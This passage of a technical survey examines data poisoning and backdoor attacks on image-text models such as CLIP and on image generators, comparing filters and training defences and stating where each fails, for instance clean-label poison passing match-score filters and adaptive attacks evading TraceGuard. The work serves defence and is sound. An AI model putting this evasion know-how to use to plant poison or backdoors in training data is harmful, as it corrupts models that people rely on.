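With plentiful data, the best cap is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$ and the damage to $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$. For $q = 2$, the damage is proportional to $\varepsilon^{0.5}$ with scarce data and to $\varepsilon$ with plentiful data, so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth when data is scarce and to a hundredth when it is plentiful. For $q$ below about 1.24, the damage falls faster with scarce data.

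A growing web crawl probably adds both more pictures of common subjects, such as dogs, and new subjects with only a few pictures each. If $q$ isn't too low, dilution should protect common subjects better than rare ones, as in Nightshade's results.

The assumptions limit this comparison. They place the poison on random quantities, whereas an attacker would concentrate it on one. The best cap also depends on the poisoned share, which a builder wouldn't know. Halder and colleagues confirmed both exponents in simulations, but applying them to real language models requires further assumptions about training.

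In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analyze how strong a backdoor trigger must be when a share $\pi$ of one class is poisoned. In a linear model, the poison tilts the classifier by an amount proportional to $\pi\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength. Adding the trigger to a test image moves the image by $\alpha$, so the total effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^2$. A model that can learn a new feature builds a detector for the trigger, and the detector's effect is proportional to $\pi\alpha^4$.

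Keeping the effect constant requires

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}\ \text{(linear)}, \qquad \alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}\ \text{(feature learning)}$$

If the poisoned share of the data falls to a hundredth of its original value, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about three times as strong against the other model.

Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the near-constant count of poisoned examples in language models. Their theory only partly explains that count, because it still predicts that an unchanged trigger gets weaker as the poisoned share falls. It also assumes unlimited data, so its equations don't include a count of poisoned examples. Their experiments used poisoned shares of between 1% and 36%, far above the rates in web-scale attacks. The theory does explain why an attacker could offset dilution with fairly little effort.

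### Which clean pairs compete with the poison

Random mismatches largely cancel, while an attacker's pairs add up because they all push the same way. Clean pairs resist that push only if they teach something incompatible with it. As a rough approximation, suppose each poisoned pair pushes a concept one unit in the wrong direction, and each of its $n$ clean pairs pushes it $c$ units back. The attacker then needs about

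$$m = c\,n$$

poisoned pairs, which gives the straight line that Shan and colleagues found. Their 2% corresponds to a $c$ of 0.02. For visibly wrong captions, it took about 1,000 poisoned pairs to overcome 2,260 clean ones, so $c$ was about 0.4. By this measure, it takes 50 clean pictures of dogs to offset one Nightshade image, but only two or three to offset a cat with a caption about a dog. The likely reason is that the Nightshade images are so consistent with one another.

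For a backdoor, almost no clean pair contains the trigger, so $n$ is close to zero. The attacker needs enough poisoned pairs for the model to learn the association, but not a fixed proportion of the dataset. Targeting a single photograph is an intermediate case, because similar photographs with correct captions partly counteract the poisoned pairs.

### A test with billions of pairs

If this account is right, a backdoor in CLIP would need about as many poisoned pairs in a dataset of billions as in one of millions. Carlini and Terzis's test of dataset size can't confirm this because it stopped at 3 million pairs. It also made 30 passes through the data, so 300 poisoned pairs appeared 9,000 times in total. Training on billions of pairs may use each pair only once, and it may use much larger batches, in which each pair has less influence on a training step.

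A better test would be to plant 300, 3,000 and 30,000 poisoned pairs in each of DataComp's four pools, which range from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion pairs. Every model would have the same design and batch size and make one pass through its data. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, 300 should work equally well in all four pools. If it depends on their share of the data, 300 pairs in the smallest pool should work as well as 3,000 in the next and 30,000 in the third, since each is 0.0023% of its pool. Researchers would need to measure how often the model gives the attacker's label, because the similarity score can stay high when the attack fails.

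The same design could test attacks on single photographs and everyday words. These tests should include two extra sets of runs, one that adds clean pairs about the target and one that adds the same number of unrelated clean pairs. If competition between clean and poisoned pairs explains the results, only the pairs about the target should weaken the attack much.

Carlini and Terzis needed about 100 GPU-hours for 30 passes through 3 million pairs. At that speed, running each of the 12 backdoor combinations once would take about 47,000 GPU-hours in total, roughly five times what they used for their main backdoor experiment.

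## Can a match score detect deliberate mismatch?

Many dataset builders already discard pairs with low match scores. This filter also removes most poison with visibly wrong captions, but it misses most poison that looks correctly captioned, because those pairs have ordinary scores. Filters that compare each pair with the rest of the dataset find much more poison in tests, though their results are less stable than the averages suggest.

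### Filters against Nightshade

Shan and colleagues tested several filters on 300 poisoned pairs per concept. They set each filter to remove 10% of clean pairs, so a filter no better than random removal would catch 10% of the poison.

| Filter | Type of poison | Poison removed |
|---|---|---|
| Match between image and caption | Dirty-label | 89% |
| Match between image and caption | Nightshade (clean-label) | 47% |
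| High training loss | Nightshade | 47% |
| Unusual training gradient | Nightshade | Under 32% |

The loss filter removes the pairs on which an already trained, clean generator makes the largest errors. Poisoned pairs should produce large errors, but so do many odd or badly captioned pairs from the web. After this filter, 159 of the 300 Nightshade images remained, more than the roughly 100 that an attack needs, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 5%. The match filter lowered the success rate by less than 4%.

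Nightshade images match their captions slightly worse than ordinary web images, but the difference is too small to help detect them. Shan and colleagues suggest that this is because a scorer learns a picture's general content, while a generator's encoder has to preserve the fine detail that Nightshade alters. A scorer sensitive to the same detail might do better. LightShed later detected nearly all Nightshade images, but by learning the pattern that Nightshade adds, not by checking captions.

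Two other defences failed. Looking for sudden increases in a concept's frequency doesn't work because frequencies already vary too much. More than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between two random samples of 500,000 LAION pairs, while 300 poisoned pairs usually changed a concept's frequency by less than 30%. Rewriting every caption with BLIP lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6%, because its captions usually contained the concept the attacker wanted.

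The match filter catches 89% of dirty-label poison, which is useful to a builder who already planned to discard low-scoring pairs, but it is not a way to find out whether someone has attacked a dataset. Shan and colleagues report that 91% of the pairs it flagged were poisoned, but that figure implies that about half the pairs in the test set were poisoned. In a crawl of 3 million pairs with 300 poisoned ones, the same filter would remove 267 poisoned pairs and about 300,000 clean ones, so fewer than one in a thousand of the flagged pairs would be poisoned.

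### A comparison of 19 attacks

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, reproducing 19 attacks at their original poisoning rates. Eight of the attacks target models that match images with text, and nine target vision-language models that write captions or answer questions. The other two come from research on image-only models. None targets an image generator, so the results provide no direct evidence about Nightshade.

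Li and colleagues compared their own method, TraceGuard, with three other filters. The first was the plain CLIP score, set to discard about 5% of each dataset. The second, VDC, uses a vision-language model to check whether the text agrees with the image. The third, the density filter, is Huang and colleagues' detector. The table gives the share of poison that each filter removed in eight of the 19 attacks, followed by the averages for all 19.

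| Attack | CLIP score | VDC | Density | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% | 98.4% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Targeted poisoning of single photographs | 100% | 32.0% | 0% | 100% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 9.1% | 74.7% | 4.0% | 100% |
| C² | 1.1% | 18.3% | 4.4% | 99.6% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
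| MP-Nav | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Average recall, all 19 | 36.5% | 46.9% | 7.4% | 98.4% |
| Average share of clean pairs removed | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

In Carlini and Terzis's attacks, shown in the first two rows, the captions plainly don't fit the images. Shadowcast and MP-Nav instead use plausible pairs to make a model confuse one concept with another. Text-Guided Backdoor uses an ordinary word as the trigger and also alters the images slightly.

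Filtering by CLIP score removed an average of 36.5% of the poison, but few individual attacks were close to that average. The filter removed over 93% of the poison in six attacks, between 13% and 27% in three, and under 10% in ten. For those ten, it did little better than discarding pairs at random, or did worse. Whether a match score works therefore depends almost entirely on the kind of poison, which the attacker chooses.

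VDC had a higher average, but it also removed almost a quarter of the clean pairs. It is a more elaborate check of whether a caption fits than CLIP score, yet it caught only 32% of the targeted poison, while CLIP score removed all of it.

One of the CLIP score's high removal rates is doubtful. In the main comparison, the score removed 97.7% of the poison from a backdoor called BadCLIP. In a separate experiment on BadCLIP, it detected only 2% of the poison while flagging 5% of clean pairs. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but Li and colleagues may have used different versions of the attack.

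### How many poisoned pairs remain

If an attacker planted 300 poisoned pairs, about 8 would remain at the 97.4% recall for patch backdoors, and about 297 at the 1.1% recall for C².

Eight pairs are probably too few for a backdoor in a dataset of millions, since Carlini and Terzis's backdoor was already weakening at 75 pairs. Eight could still be enough to attack a single photograph, where three pairs sometimes worked. Filtering by CLIP score removed all of that kind of poison in Li and colleagues' test, but the dataset had only about 100,000 pairs, and a filter that catches all of a few hundred poisoned pairs can still miss one occasionally.

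Training results would be better evidence than these counts, but for the patch backdoor they are too noisy to use. TraceGuard removed every poisoned pair and lowered the attack success rate by 37.5 percentage points, while the density filter removed only 4.8% of the poison yet appeared to lower the rate by 62.5 points. Most of the reported changes are multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests there were only eight test cases.

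### What a stricter filter might do

Filtering by CLIP score discarded only about 5% of the pairs in this comparison, whereas DataComp's standard filter discards 70% and LAION-5B's discarded about 90%. Neither Li and colleagues nor Shan and colleagues tested such strict filtering against poison, so its effect can only be inferred.

If a dataset has 3 million pairs, 300 of them poisoned, and a filter keeps the 30% with the highest match scores, the number of poisoned pairs that pass depends on how their scores compare with the rest. The last row assumes that 90% of the poisoned pairs pass.

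| Poison's match scores | Poisoned pairs left | Share of the kept data |
|---|---|---|
| Far below ordinary pairs | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| The same spread as ordinary pairs | 90 | 0.01%, as before |
| Above most ordinary pairs | 270 | 0.03% |

A deep cut should be very effective against visibly wrong captions, including most of the few that survive a 5% cut. It doesn't help against poison with average scores, even though it removes 210 of the 300 pairs. If the builder keeps the amount of training fixed, as DataComp does, the model sees each remaining pair about 3.3 times as often, so the 90 pairs left get as many training steps as the original 300 would have. When the poison scores well, the filter makes it three times as common in the remaining data. That would help the attacker if the share of poison matters, but make little difference if only the number of poisoned pairs does.

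Li and colleagues measured the match scores of poisoned pairs from five attacks. In four of them, the typical poisoned pair scored about the same as the typical clean one. Shadowcast's pairs scored noticeably lower, but a filter that removes the lowest-scoring 5% of all pairs would catch only 2% of them. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% would probably eliminate most of Shadowcast's poison.

But these comparisons used fairly clean datasets. In a raw web crawl, many captions are just file names or product codes, and a fluent caption that fits its picture will outscore most of them. On that kind of data, clean-label poison may well fall in the last row of the table. A match filter also can't catch pictures that an attacker swaps in through expired domains after the filter has run.

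### Sparse neighbourhoods

Since the pair alone may contain no visible error, other filters examine how it relates to the rest of the dataset. Huang and colleagues' method measures local density, which is how closely an image's embedding is surrounded by others. A simple version compares the distance $r_k(x)$ from image $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour with the same distance for each of its neighbours:

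$$\text{outlier score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{r_k(x)}{r_k(x_j)}$$

A score near 1 is normal. If an image's tenth neighbour is at a distance of 0.6 and the same distance for each of its neighbours is 0.3, the score is 2, so the image lies in an emptier region than its neighbours do. The score makes this comparison because some subjects are rarer than others, and a picture of an unusual fish should not look suspicious merely because there are few pictures of fish.

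Huang and colleagues found that standard detectors of this kind easily pick out backdoored images. They could scan the roughly 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions in 15 minutes on four graphics cards. But in Li and colleagues' comparison, the method had an average recall of 7.4%, and only 4.8% for the patch backdoor, the kind of attack Huang and colleagues designed it to detect.

The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different embeddings. Huang and colleagues took theirs from a model trained on the poisoned data. Such a model places patched images close together, as Carlini and Terzis found, and far from other images. Because the poison is so rare, a random sample of the dataset contains few other patched images, so each patched image is in a sparse neighbourhood. An ordinary CLIP model has not learned to group images by the patch, so it will place a patched image of a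 dog among other images of dogs.

Li and colleagues don't state which encoder they used for this filter, but their own defence uses a frozen public model and has to work before anyone trains on the data. They also measured density with fixed encoders in five attacks. A measure combining image and text density never flagged more than 7% of the poison when it flagged 5% of clean pairs. Image density alone flagged 75% of the poison from MP-Nav, which concentrates its poison in one visual neighbourhood.

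Two of the low results have simpler explanations. ToxicTextCLIP poisons the text, so an image-density filter finds nothing unusual in the images. Targeted poisoning repeats one photograph with many captions, and the identical copies are each other's nearest neighbours, so the region looks crowded instead of empty. For both attacks, the filter removed no pairs, clean or poisoned, so its settings may also have been unsuitable.

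The 7.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how well Huang and colleagues' method works when used as intended. It does suggest that the method can't reliably screen data before training. To use it as intended, a builder has to train one model on the suspect data, filter the data, and then train again.

### Comparing neighbours in images and text

*LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2024) looks for captions that disagree with those of similar images, and for images that disagree with those of similar captions. In one example, a photograph of a train has the caption "This is a plane from the front view". The most similar images are of other trains and have captions about trains, while the most similar captions are about planes and belong to images of planes.

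LEMoN adds these two comparisons to the usual match score. With $d$ for distance between embeddings, the suspicion score of image $x$ and caption $y$ is roughly

$$s = d(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(y,\,y_j^{\text{img}}) + \frac{\gamma}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} d(x,\,x_j^{\text{txt}})$$

where $y_j^{\text{img}}$ are the captions of the $k$ most similar images, and $x_j^{\text{txt}}$ are the images of the $k$ most similar captions. The constants β and γ set how much the neighbours count. The full version gives less weight to distant neighbours and to those that look mismatched themselves.

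Zhang and colleagues tested this on accidental errors, not on poison. They replaced 40% of the captions in four datasets, often with captions that shared something with the right one, such as a noun. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong pair gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50%. "Tuned" means they chose β, γ and the other settings using examples with known errors.

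| Dataset | CLIP score | LEMoN, fixed settings | LEMoN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K (photographs) | 94.8% | 93.6% | 94.5% |
| MSCOCO (photographs) | 93.8% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| Film posters and plots | 85.1% | 84.3% | 86.0% |
| Chest X-rays and reports | 64.1% | 66.3% | 70.4% |

For photographs and film posters, the neighbours helped little, and without tuning they made the score slightly worse. Tuning needed only a few hundred labelled examples, but a defender who doesn't know what the poison looks like can't supply them. The neighbours helped most clearly on X-rays, where the scorer was weak. Training a new CLIP model on the X-ray data, including the wrong reports, raised the fixed version to 77.0%. This fits Pareek and colleagues' argument that a model trained on noisy pairs can still rank them.

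The benefit nearly disappeared on web data. Zhang and colleagues filtered 2.9 million pairs from Conceptual Captions down to 1 million and trained a CLIP model on them. Selecting pairs with LEMoN worked slightly better than selecting them by CLIP score, but both did worse than training on all 2.9 million.

Their theory also indicates when a comparison with neighbours would fail against poison. Consider the part of the score that uses similar captions. Let ζ be the average share of those captions that really describe the same thing, and $p$ the share that belong to mislabelled pairs. If unrelated images are at an average distance of $\mu_1$ and related ones at $\mu_2$, the average difference between a wrong pair's score and a right pair's is

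$$\zeta\,(1-p)\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

With ζ = 0.8 and distances of 0.5 and 0.2 (invented values), the difference is 0.22 when 10% of the neighbours are mislabelled and 0.02 when 90% are. An accidental error usually has correctly labelled neighbours, but an attacker who targets a rare subject could supply most of the neighbours, so they would no longer expose the error.

The problem could be worse in practice than the formula implies, because the theory assumes that mislabelled pairs have nothing in common. If a hundred dog photographs all have captions about the same rare bus, many of the captions most similar to each one also belong to dog photographs, so the poisoned pairs would make each other look correctly matched.

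A high AUROC is also weak evidence that a filter would work well on rare poison. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) gives an example from related work on attacks that poison records of people's preferences among generated images. One detector had an AUROC of 0.808 but caught only 6.4% of the poison when set to flag 1% of clean data. A 1% false-positive rate would also remove 30,000 clean pairs from a set of 3 million.

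### Looking for pairs that push the same way

TraceGuard takes advantage of the poisoned pairs' similarity to each other. Li and colleagues start from the observation that an attacker can disguise each pair, but the pairs must still have a combined effect on the model. Let $g_i$ be the gradient for pair $i$ in one layer, $h_i$ the layer's input and $\delta_i$ the gradient at its output. For $m$ pairs in the same attack,

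$$\left\lVert\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} g_i\right\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

The left side is large only if the gradients reinforce each other, which requires pairs with similar inputs that push the output in the same direction. An attacker who makes the pairs more varied risks weakening the attack.

A defender can't compute these gradients without training a model, so TraceGuard looks for side effects in embeddings from a public CLIP model:

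| Measure | What counts as suspicious |
|---|---|
| Neighbour support (one measure in each direction) | Similar images have different texts, or similar texts have different images |
| Neighbour disagreement | Going to similar images and then to similar texts leads to different pairs than going in the opposite order |
| Support gap | The pair is close to its neighbours in images but not in text, or the reverse |
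| Phrase frequency | The text contains a phrase that many other texts also contain |
| Erasure gain | Deleting one phrase makes the text fit the captions of similar images much better |

The algebra does not guarantee that any of these measures will expose an attack, so Li and colleagues tested them on weak, medium and full-strength versions of five attacks, keeping the number of poisoned pairs the same. The measures separated poison from clean data more clearly as the attacks became stronger, but different measures worked for different attacks. With 5% of clean pairs flagged, phrase frequency found all of the poison in Text-Guided Backdoor but only 2% in Shadowcast. Neighbour disagreement found 9% and 90%, respectively.

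TraceGuard therefore keeps several rankings and looks for agreement between them:

1. It sorts the dataset in five ways, using different combinations of the six measures.
2. For each pair, it counts how many of the five rankings place it in the most suspicious 10%.
3. It picks the ranking whose top pairs also do badly in the others, and decides how far down that list to cut.
4. It tries to correct the selection, either by collecting every pair that shares a rare phrase common among the suspects, or by finding a sharp drop in one of the measures.

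To choose the cut in step 3, TraceGuard takes the average count inside the suspicious set minus the average outside, $c$, and maximises

$$p\,(c - 2)$$

where $p$ is the share of the dataset above the cut. Suppose the top 5% appear in 4 of the 5 rankings on average. The average over the whole dataset is always 0.5, so the rest average 0.32, and the result is 0.05 × 1.68 = 0.084. If widening the cut to 10% lowers the top group's average to 2.6, the result falls to 0.033, so TraceGuard keeps the cut at 5%. It needs no estimate of how much poison there is.

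On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones, and its recall never fell below 90%. After training on the filtered data, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. For BadCLIP++, TraceGuard cut the attack success rate from 88.7% to 4.2%, while removing the same number of pairs at random left it at 88.8%.

Averaging the six measures into one ranking worked much worse. With the same number of pairs removed, five attacks still succeeded between 24% and 100% of the time. Step 4 also made a large difference in some cases: for MP-Nav, for example, it raised recall from 5% to 100% and reduced the share of clean pairs removed from 20.1% to 4.4%.

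Some models became less accurate after filtering, by 18.8 points for Shadowcast and 14.2 for MP-Nav. Removing only the poison caused a similar drop, so the loss of clean pairs wasn't the main reason. Against the patch backdoor and targeted poisoning, TraceGuard's recall was at most a few points higher than that of a plain CLIP score.

### Where TraceGuard fails

Li and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate. Against BadCLIP++, TraceGuard found no poisoned pairs at any of the four rates they tried below 5%, although it removed 10% of the dataset each time. Yet it had a perfect score against the same attack in the main comparison, where the removal figures imply that only about 0.3% of the pairs were poisoned. A minimum poisoning rate can't explain both results. The researchers had resampled the clean and poisoned pairs for the second test, so small changes in a dataset's composition may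 determine whether TraceGuard works. Web-scale attacks use much lower rates, often 0.01% or less.

TraceGuard can miss an attack when a dataset contains several. In a balanced mixture of four attacks, it removed at least 90% of the poison from three and under 1% from BadCLIP++. When the only two attacks were BadCLIP++ and a patch backdoor, it instead missed most of the patch backdoor's poison, with a recall of 4.7%. TraceGuard selects a single suspicious set, which may not cover every attack. It still did well in some cases against attackers who knew how it worked, but one adaptation of Text-Guided Backdoor cut recall from 100% to 12.7%. TraceGuard also removes pairs from datasets that contain no poison, and its results depend on the encoder. A later section covers both.

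Scale is another obstacle. The largest dataset in these tests had about 592,000 pairs and took three to four hours to process. Processing time grew roughly in proportion to size, so the 5.85 billion pairs of LAION-5B would take about four years on the same equipment. More machines would shorten this, but a search for neighbours is harder to split across machines than a CLIP-score filter.

Even high recall may not stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison in ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. When Li and colleagues removed only the poison that TraceGuard had found and kept all the clean pairs, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. When they removed all of the poison, it succeeded 1.6% of the time. Judging by the removal figures, about 1% of the 100,000 pairs were poisoned, so roughly 80 poisoned pairs were enough for the attack to usually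 succeed. CLIP score had slightly higher recall, at 93.7%, and lowered the success rate by 46 points. One defence used during training, covered in the next section, lowered it by 93 points.

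## Can training be made to ignore mismatched pairs?

A builder can also leave suspicious pairs in the dataset and change how the model learns from them. Methods for accidental mismatches rely on the model learning matched pairs before mismatched ones, but it may not learn poisoned pairs in that order. Methods built for poison have cut attack success rates to almost nothing in their developers' tests. Other researchers got much worse results with most of them, and some defences ruined the model's ordinary performance.

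### Softer targets for accidental mismatches

Researchers call accidental mismatches noisy correspondence. *Learning with Noisy Correspondence for Cross-modal Matching* (Zhenyu Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds on the observation that neural networks fit consistent patterns before they memorise exceptions. Thousands of dog photographs with dog captions push the model the same way, while a dog photograph with a caption about a bus is an exception that the model has to learn separately. Mismatched pairs therefore tend to have higher losses early in training.

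The method fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for each group, to estimate the probability that a pair is matched. Training normally requires the stored caption to score higher than other captions by a fixed margin, but the method shrinks this margin for doubtful pairs, in the extreme case to zero. Two networks train side by side, each sorting the pairs for the other, to keep either from reinforcing its own mistakes.

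A similar idea works with CLIP's loss. In the first section's example, the dog photo has a loss of 0.24 if the dataset stores the dog caption and 2.24 if it stores the bus caption. Suppose that 80% of all pairs form a group with an average loss of 0.5, and the other 20% a group with an average of 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 (invented numbers). A pair with a loss of 2.24 then has a probability $w$ of about 0.01 of being matched. The softer target mixes the stored caption with the model's current shares:

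$$\text{target}_{ij} = w\,\mathbb{1}[j\text{ is the stored caption}] + (1-w)\,p_{ij}$$

If training treats this target as fixed, every push is multiplied by $w$. The pull of the dog photo towards the bus caption falls from 0.89 to about 0.01, so the mistake does almost no harm. But a correct caption with unusual wording might have a loss of 1.8, which gives it a $w$ of 0.27, and the model loses almost three quarters of that pair's useful effect.

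Researchers often test these methods by shuffling captions in a clean dataset, which creates random mismatches. Noise of Web, a newer dataset, pairs screenshots of web pages with the descriptions in the pages' code, so its mismatches arise naturally. The dataset is a harder test if its mismatches repeat, as when a site uses one description for all its pages, because a model could learn a repeated mismatch as early as a correct pair.

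### Why poison may not stand out

An attacker's pairs are consistent with one another, so a model can learn them quickly. *Better Safe than Sorry* reports that with 0.01% of the data poisoned, the match scores of poisoned and clean pairs were indistinguishable after a single ordinary pass through the dataset. An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, observed that early in training, the image and text in a poisoned pair become similar more slowly than those in a clean pair. Both findings can be true if the difference disappears within the first pass, but then a method that waits for the losses to separate would already have trained on the poisoned pairs.

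Clean-label poison may never have a high loss. *CleanCLIP* tests anti-backdoor learning, which tries to pick out poisoned pairs during training and then make the model unlearn them. It found 65% of 1,500 pairs with a visible patch and false captions, but only 3 of 1,500 when the captions were correct. Even where the method found 65% of the pairs, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time.

### Giving images different captions

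RoCLIP, the defence in the earlier of the two papers, breaks the link between an image and a false caption by training the image with a different caption. It keeps a changing pool of captions, 2% the size of the dataset. In every third pass through the data, each image trains with the pool caption whose embedding is closest to its own. A dog photo with a false caption about basketball will usually be paired with a caption about dogs or a random one. The other passes use the original captions, because the closest caption in the pool is often wrong early in training. RoCLIP also crops, recolours and blurs the images, and swaps or deletes words in the captions.

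On a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, RoCLIP cut the success rate of attacks on single photographs from 93.75% to 12.5%, and of a patch backdoor from 78% to 0%. A smaller test on 100,000 pairs measured the effects of its two parts separately. The last column shows how well a simple classifier trained on the image encoder's output did on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes.

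| Defence | Attack on single photographs | Backdoor | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| Altered images and captions | 12.5% | 0.3% | 72.9% |
| Caption pool | 0% | 0.7% | 60.1% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

Altering the images and captions stopped most of the attacks and accounted for all of the gain in accuracy. The pool stopped the remaining attacks but made the model less accurate. This accuracy test also doesn't measure the link between images and text, which the pool is most likely to damage. When the million-pair model named objects from a list of written classes, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 9.6% to 6.6%.

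Accuracy fell more in the later paper, where RoCLIP used the pool in every second pass to resist a stronger attack. With training on all three million pairs, ImageNet accuracy fell from 19.4% to 5.8%, and the average over ten datasets fell from 17.6% to 7.9%. The loss may be greatest for unusual pictures, since a small pool is unlikely to contain a caption that names their subject.

OTCCLIP also takes new captions from a pool but compares them with the image in more detail. RoCLIP uses one embedding for the whole image and one for the whole caption. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, instead compare regions of the image with words. If $s_{uv}$ is the similarity of region $u$ and word $v$, the cost of matching the image to the caption is

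$$M = \min_{T}\sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\,(1 - s_{uv})$$

Each region starts with a fixed weight, each word must end up with a fixed weight, and $T_{uv}$ is the amount moved from region $u$ to word $v$. Optimal transport means finding the plan with the lowest total transport cost. The full version adds a term that speeds up the calculation.

Suppose an image has two regions, a dog and some grass, each with a weight of 0.5. A region has a similarity of 0.9 with its own word and 0.1 with any other (invented numbers), and distance is 1 minus similarity. For a caption with the words "dog" and "grass", the best plan has a total weighted distance of 0.1. For "dog" and "bus", the grass's weight has to go to "bus", and the total rises to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. Comparing whole embeddings might miss the difference if the dog dominates both the picture and the text.

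With 0.5% of a million pairs poisoned, OTCCLIP cut the success rate of attacks on single photographs from 93.75% to 0%, and each backdoor succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. ImageNet accuracy was 10.5%. When Zhang and colleagues went back to comparing whole embeddings and kept the rest of the method, the single-photograph attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time and accuracy fell to 8.6%. They warn that the extra computation may limit the method's use on large datasets.

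### Holding back risky pairs

SafeCLIP, the method that *Better Safe than Sorry* introduced, tries to keep poisoned pairs out of ordinary training from the start:

1. For five passes, the model learns from images and captions separately. Dog photos move close to other dog photos, whatever their captions say.
2. It makes one pass of ordinary CLIP training, with steps a hundredth of the normal size. This loosely links large groups of images and captions, such as dogs and text about dogs.
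3. The program fits two bell curves to the match scores. Pairs with a probability above 90% of belonging to the high-scoring group form a safe set.
4. Ordinary training then uses only the safe set, while the model goes on learning from the risky images and captions separately. After each pass, the program scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the dataset.

In a million pairs with a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the first safe set held 11% of the data and had a poisoning rate of about 0.0004%. The share of poisoned pairs that ended up in the safe set depended on the timing of the second step. It was 0.09% with one slow pass. Without that pass it was 12.3%, because images and captions were not yet linked well enough for the scores to be very informative. With two passes it was 6.8%, because the model had begun to learn from the poisoned pairs.

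On three million pairs, SafeCLIP cut the success rate of attacks on single photographs from 93.75% to 0%, and no backdoor succeeded more than 0.3% of the time. Average accuracy over ten datasets was about the same as without a defence, but training took roughly 30% longer. The main limit is the amount of poison SafeCLIP can handle. When 0.5% of pairs were poisoned, a very high rate for a web-scale attack, the scores no longer separated most poisoned pairs from clean ones after the warm-up, although a small clean dataset could help.

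### Checking parts of the image against the caption

*Semantic Shield* (Ishmam and Thomas, 2024) uses a language model to list what a picture should contain if its caption is true. For a caption about a dog, the list might include paws and fur. The method generates 25 such features for each caption or object category and keeps the five that best fit the image. Training then links image regions to these features and discourages the model from attending to regions that match none of them, such as a patch used as a trigger. It also gives less weight to pairs whose features fit poorly overall, such as a dog photo with a caption about a boat, where no region looks like a hull or a mast.

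Semantic Shield was tested on MSCOCO and Flickr30K, two datasets with captions written by people. On MSCOCO, a patch backdoor put the attacker's choice first in 90.7% of searches with no defence and in 0.9% with Semantic Shield. Linking regions to features only reduced the figure to 9%, and adding the limit on attention instead brought it to 4.2%. The defended model was almost as good at ordinary searches, with the right caption in its top ten results 79.5% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the undefended model.

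These results may not carry over to web data. For MSCOCO, the features came from the dataset's 80 object categories. Web images don't have these labels, so their features would have to come from captions, some of which the attacker writes. Ishmam and Thomas note that an attacker could target the language model through a caption, and that the method may work less well on charts. The test also used very little poison. The stated rate of 0.01% would mean only about ten poisoned images in MSCOCO, which is surprisingly few for a 90.7% success rate, so the experiment is worth repeating.

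### Repair after training

*CleanCLIP* leaves the original training alone and fine-tunes the finished model on clean pairs, combining the ordinary CLIP loss with the matching of altered copies described earlier. For a patch backdoor in a model trained on three million pairs, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs gave these results:

| Loss used in fine-tuning | Attack success rate | ImageNet accuracy |
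|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 99.9% | 19.1% |
| CLIP loss | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| Altered copies | 0.9% | 13.1% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 18.1% |

The loss on altered copies removes the backdoor but also weakens the link between images and text, and the CLIP loss helps to preserve that link. The combination needs clean data. In a new model trained with both losses on the poisoned dataset, the backdoor still worked 90.7% of the time.

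CleanCLIP also worked on a much stronger model, OpenAI's CLIP. After researchers fine-tuned that model on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, the backdoor worked 94.6% of the time. CleanCLIP reduced this to 17% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.4 points. For a model that only has to classify images, a more thorough option is to fine-tune the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, which left no backdoor with a success rate above 0.2%. The encoder itself has to change, since Xiang and colleagues found that a backdoor survives when someone only builds a new classifier on the encoder's output.

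CleanCLIP does less against attacks that have no trigger. In one of Ishmam and Thomas's tests, an attacker paired dog photos with captions about boats and train photos with captions about zebras. CleanCLIP reduced the success rate of the dog-boat attack from 77% to 58%, but the success rate of the train-zebra attack rose from 55% to 69%. CleanCLIP also fails against some simple triggers, such as the stripes in *Perturb and Recover*.

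### Results from outside the developers' laboratories

Li and colleagues compared four of these defences with TraceGuard, their own filter, but did not test OTCCLIP. They used the official code and recommended settings where available. The first number in each cell of the table is how many percentage points the defence reduced the attack's success measure by, and the second is the change in ordinary performance. The table omits the patch backdoor because its results were too noisy.

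| Attack | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Semantic Shield | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single photographs | 0 / −13.0 | 12.5 / −76.8 | 0 / +2.2 | 0 / +0.5 |
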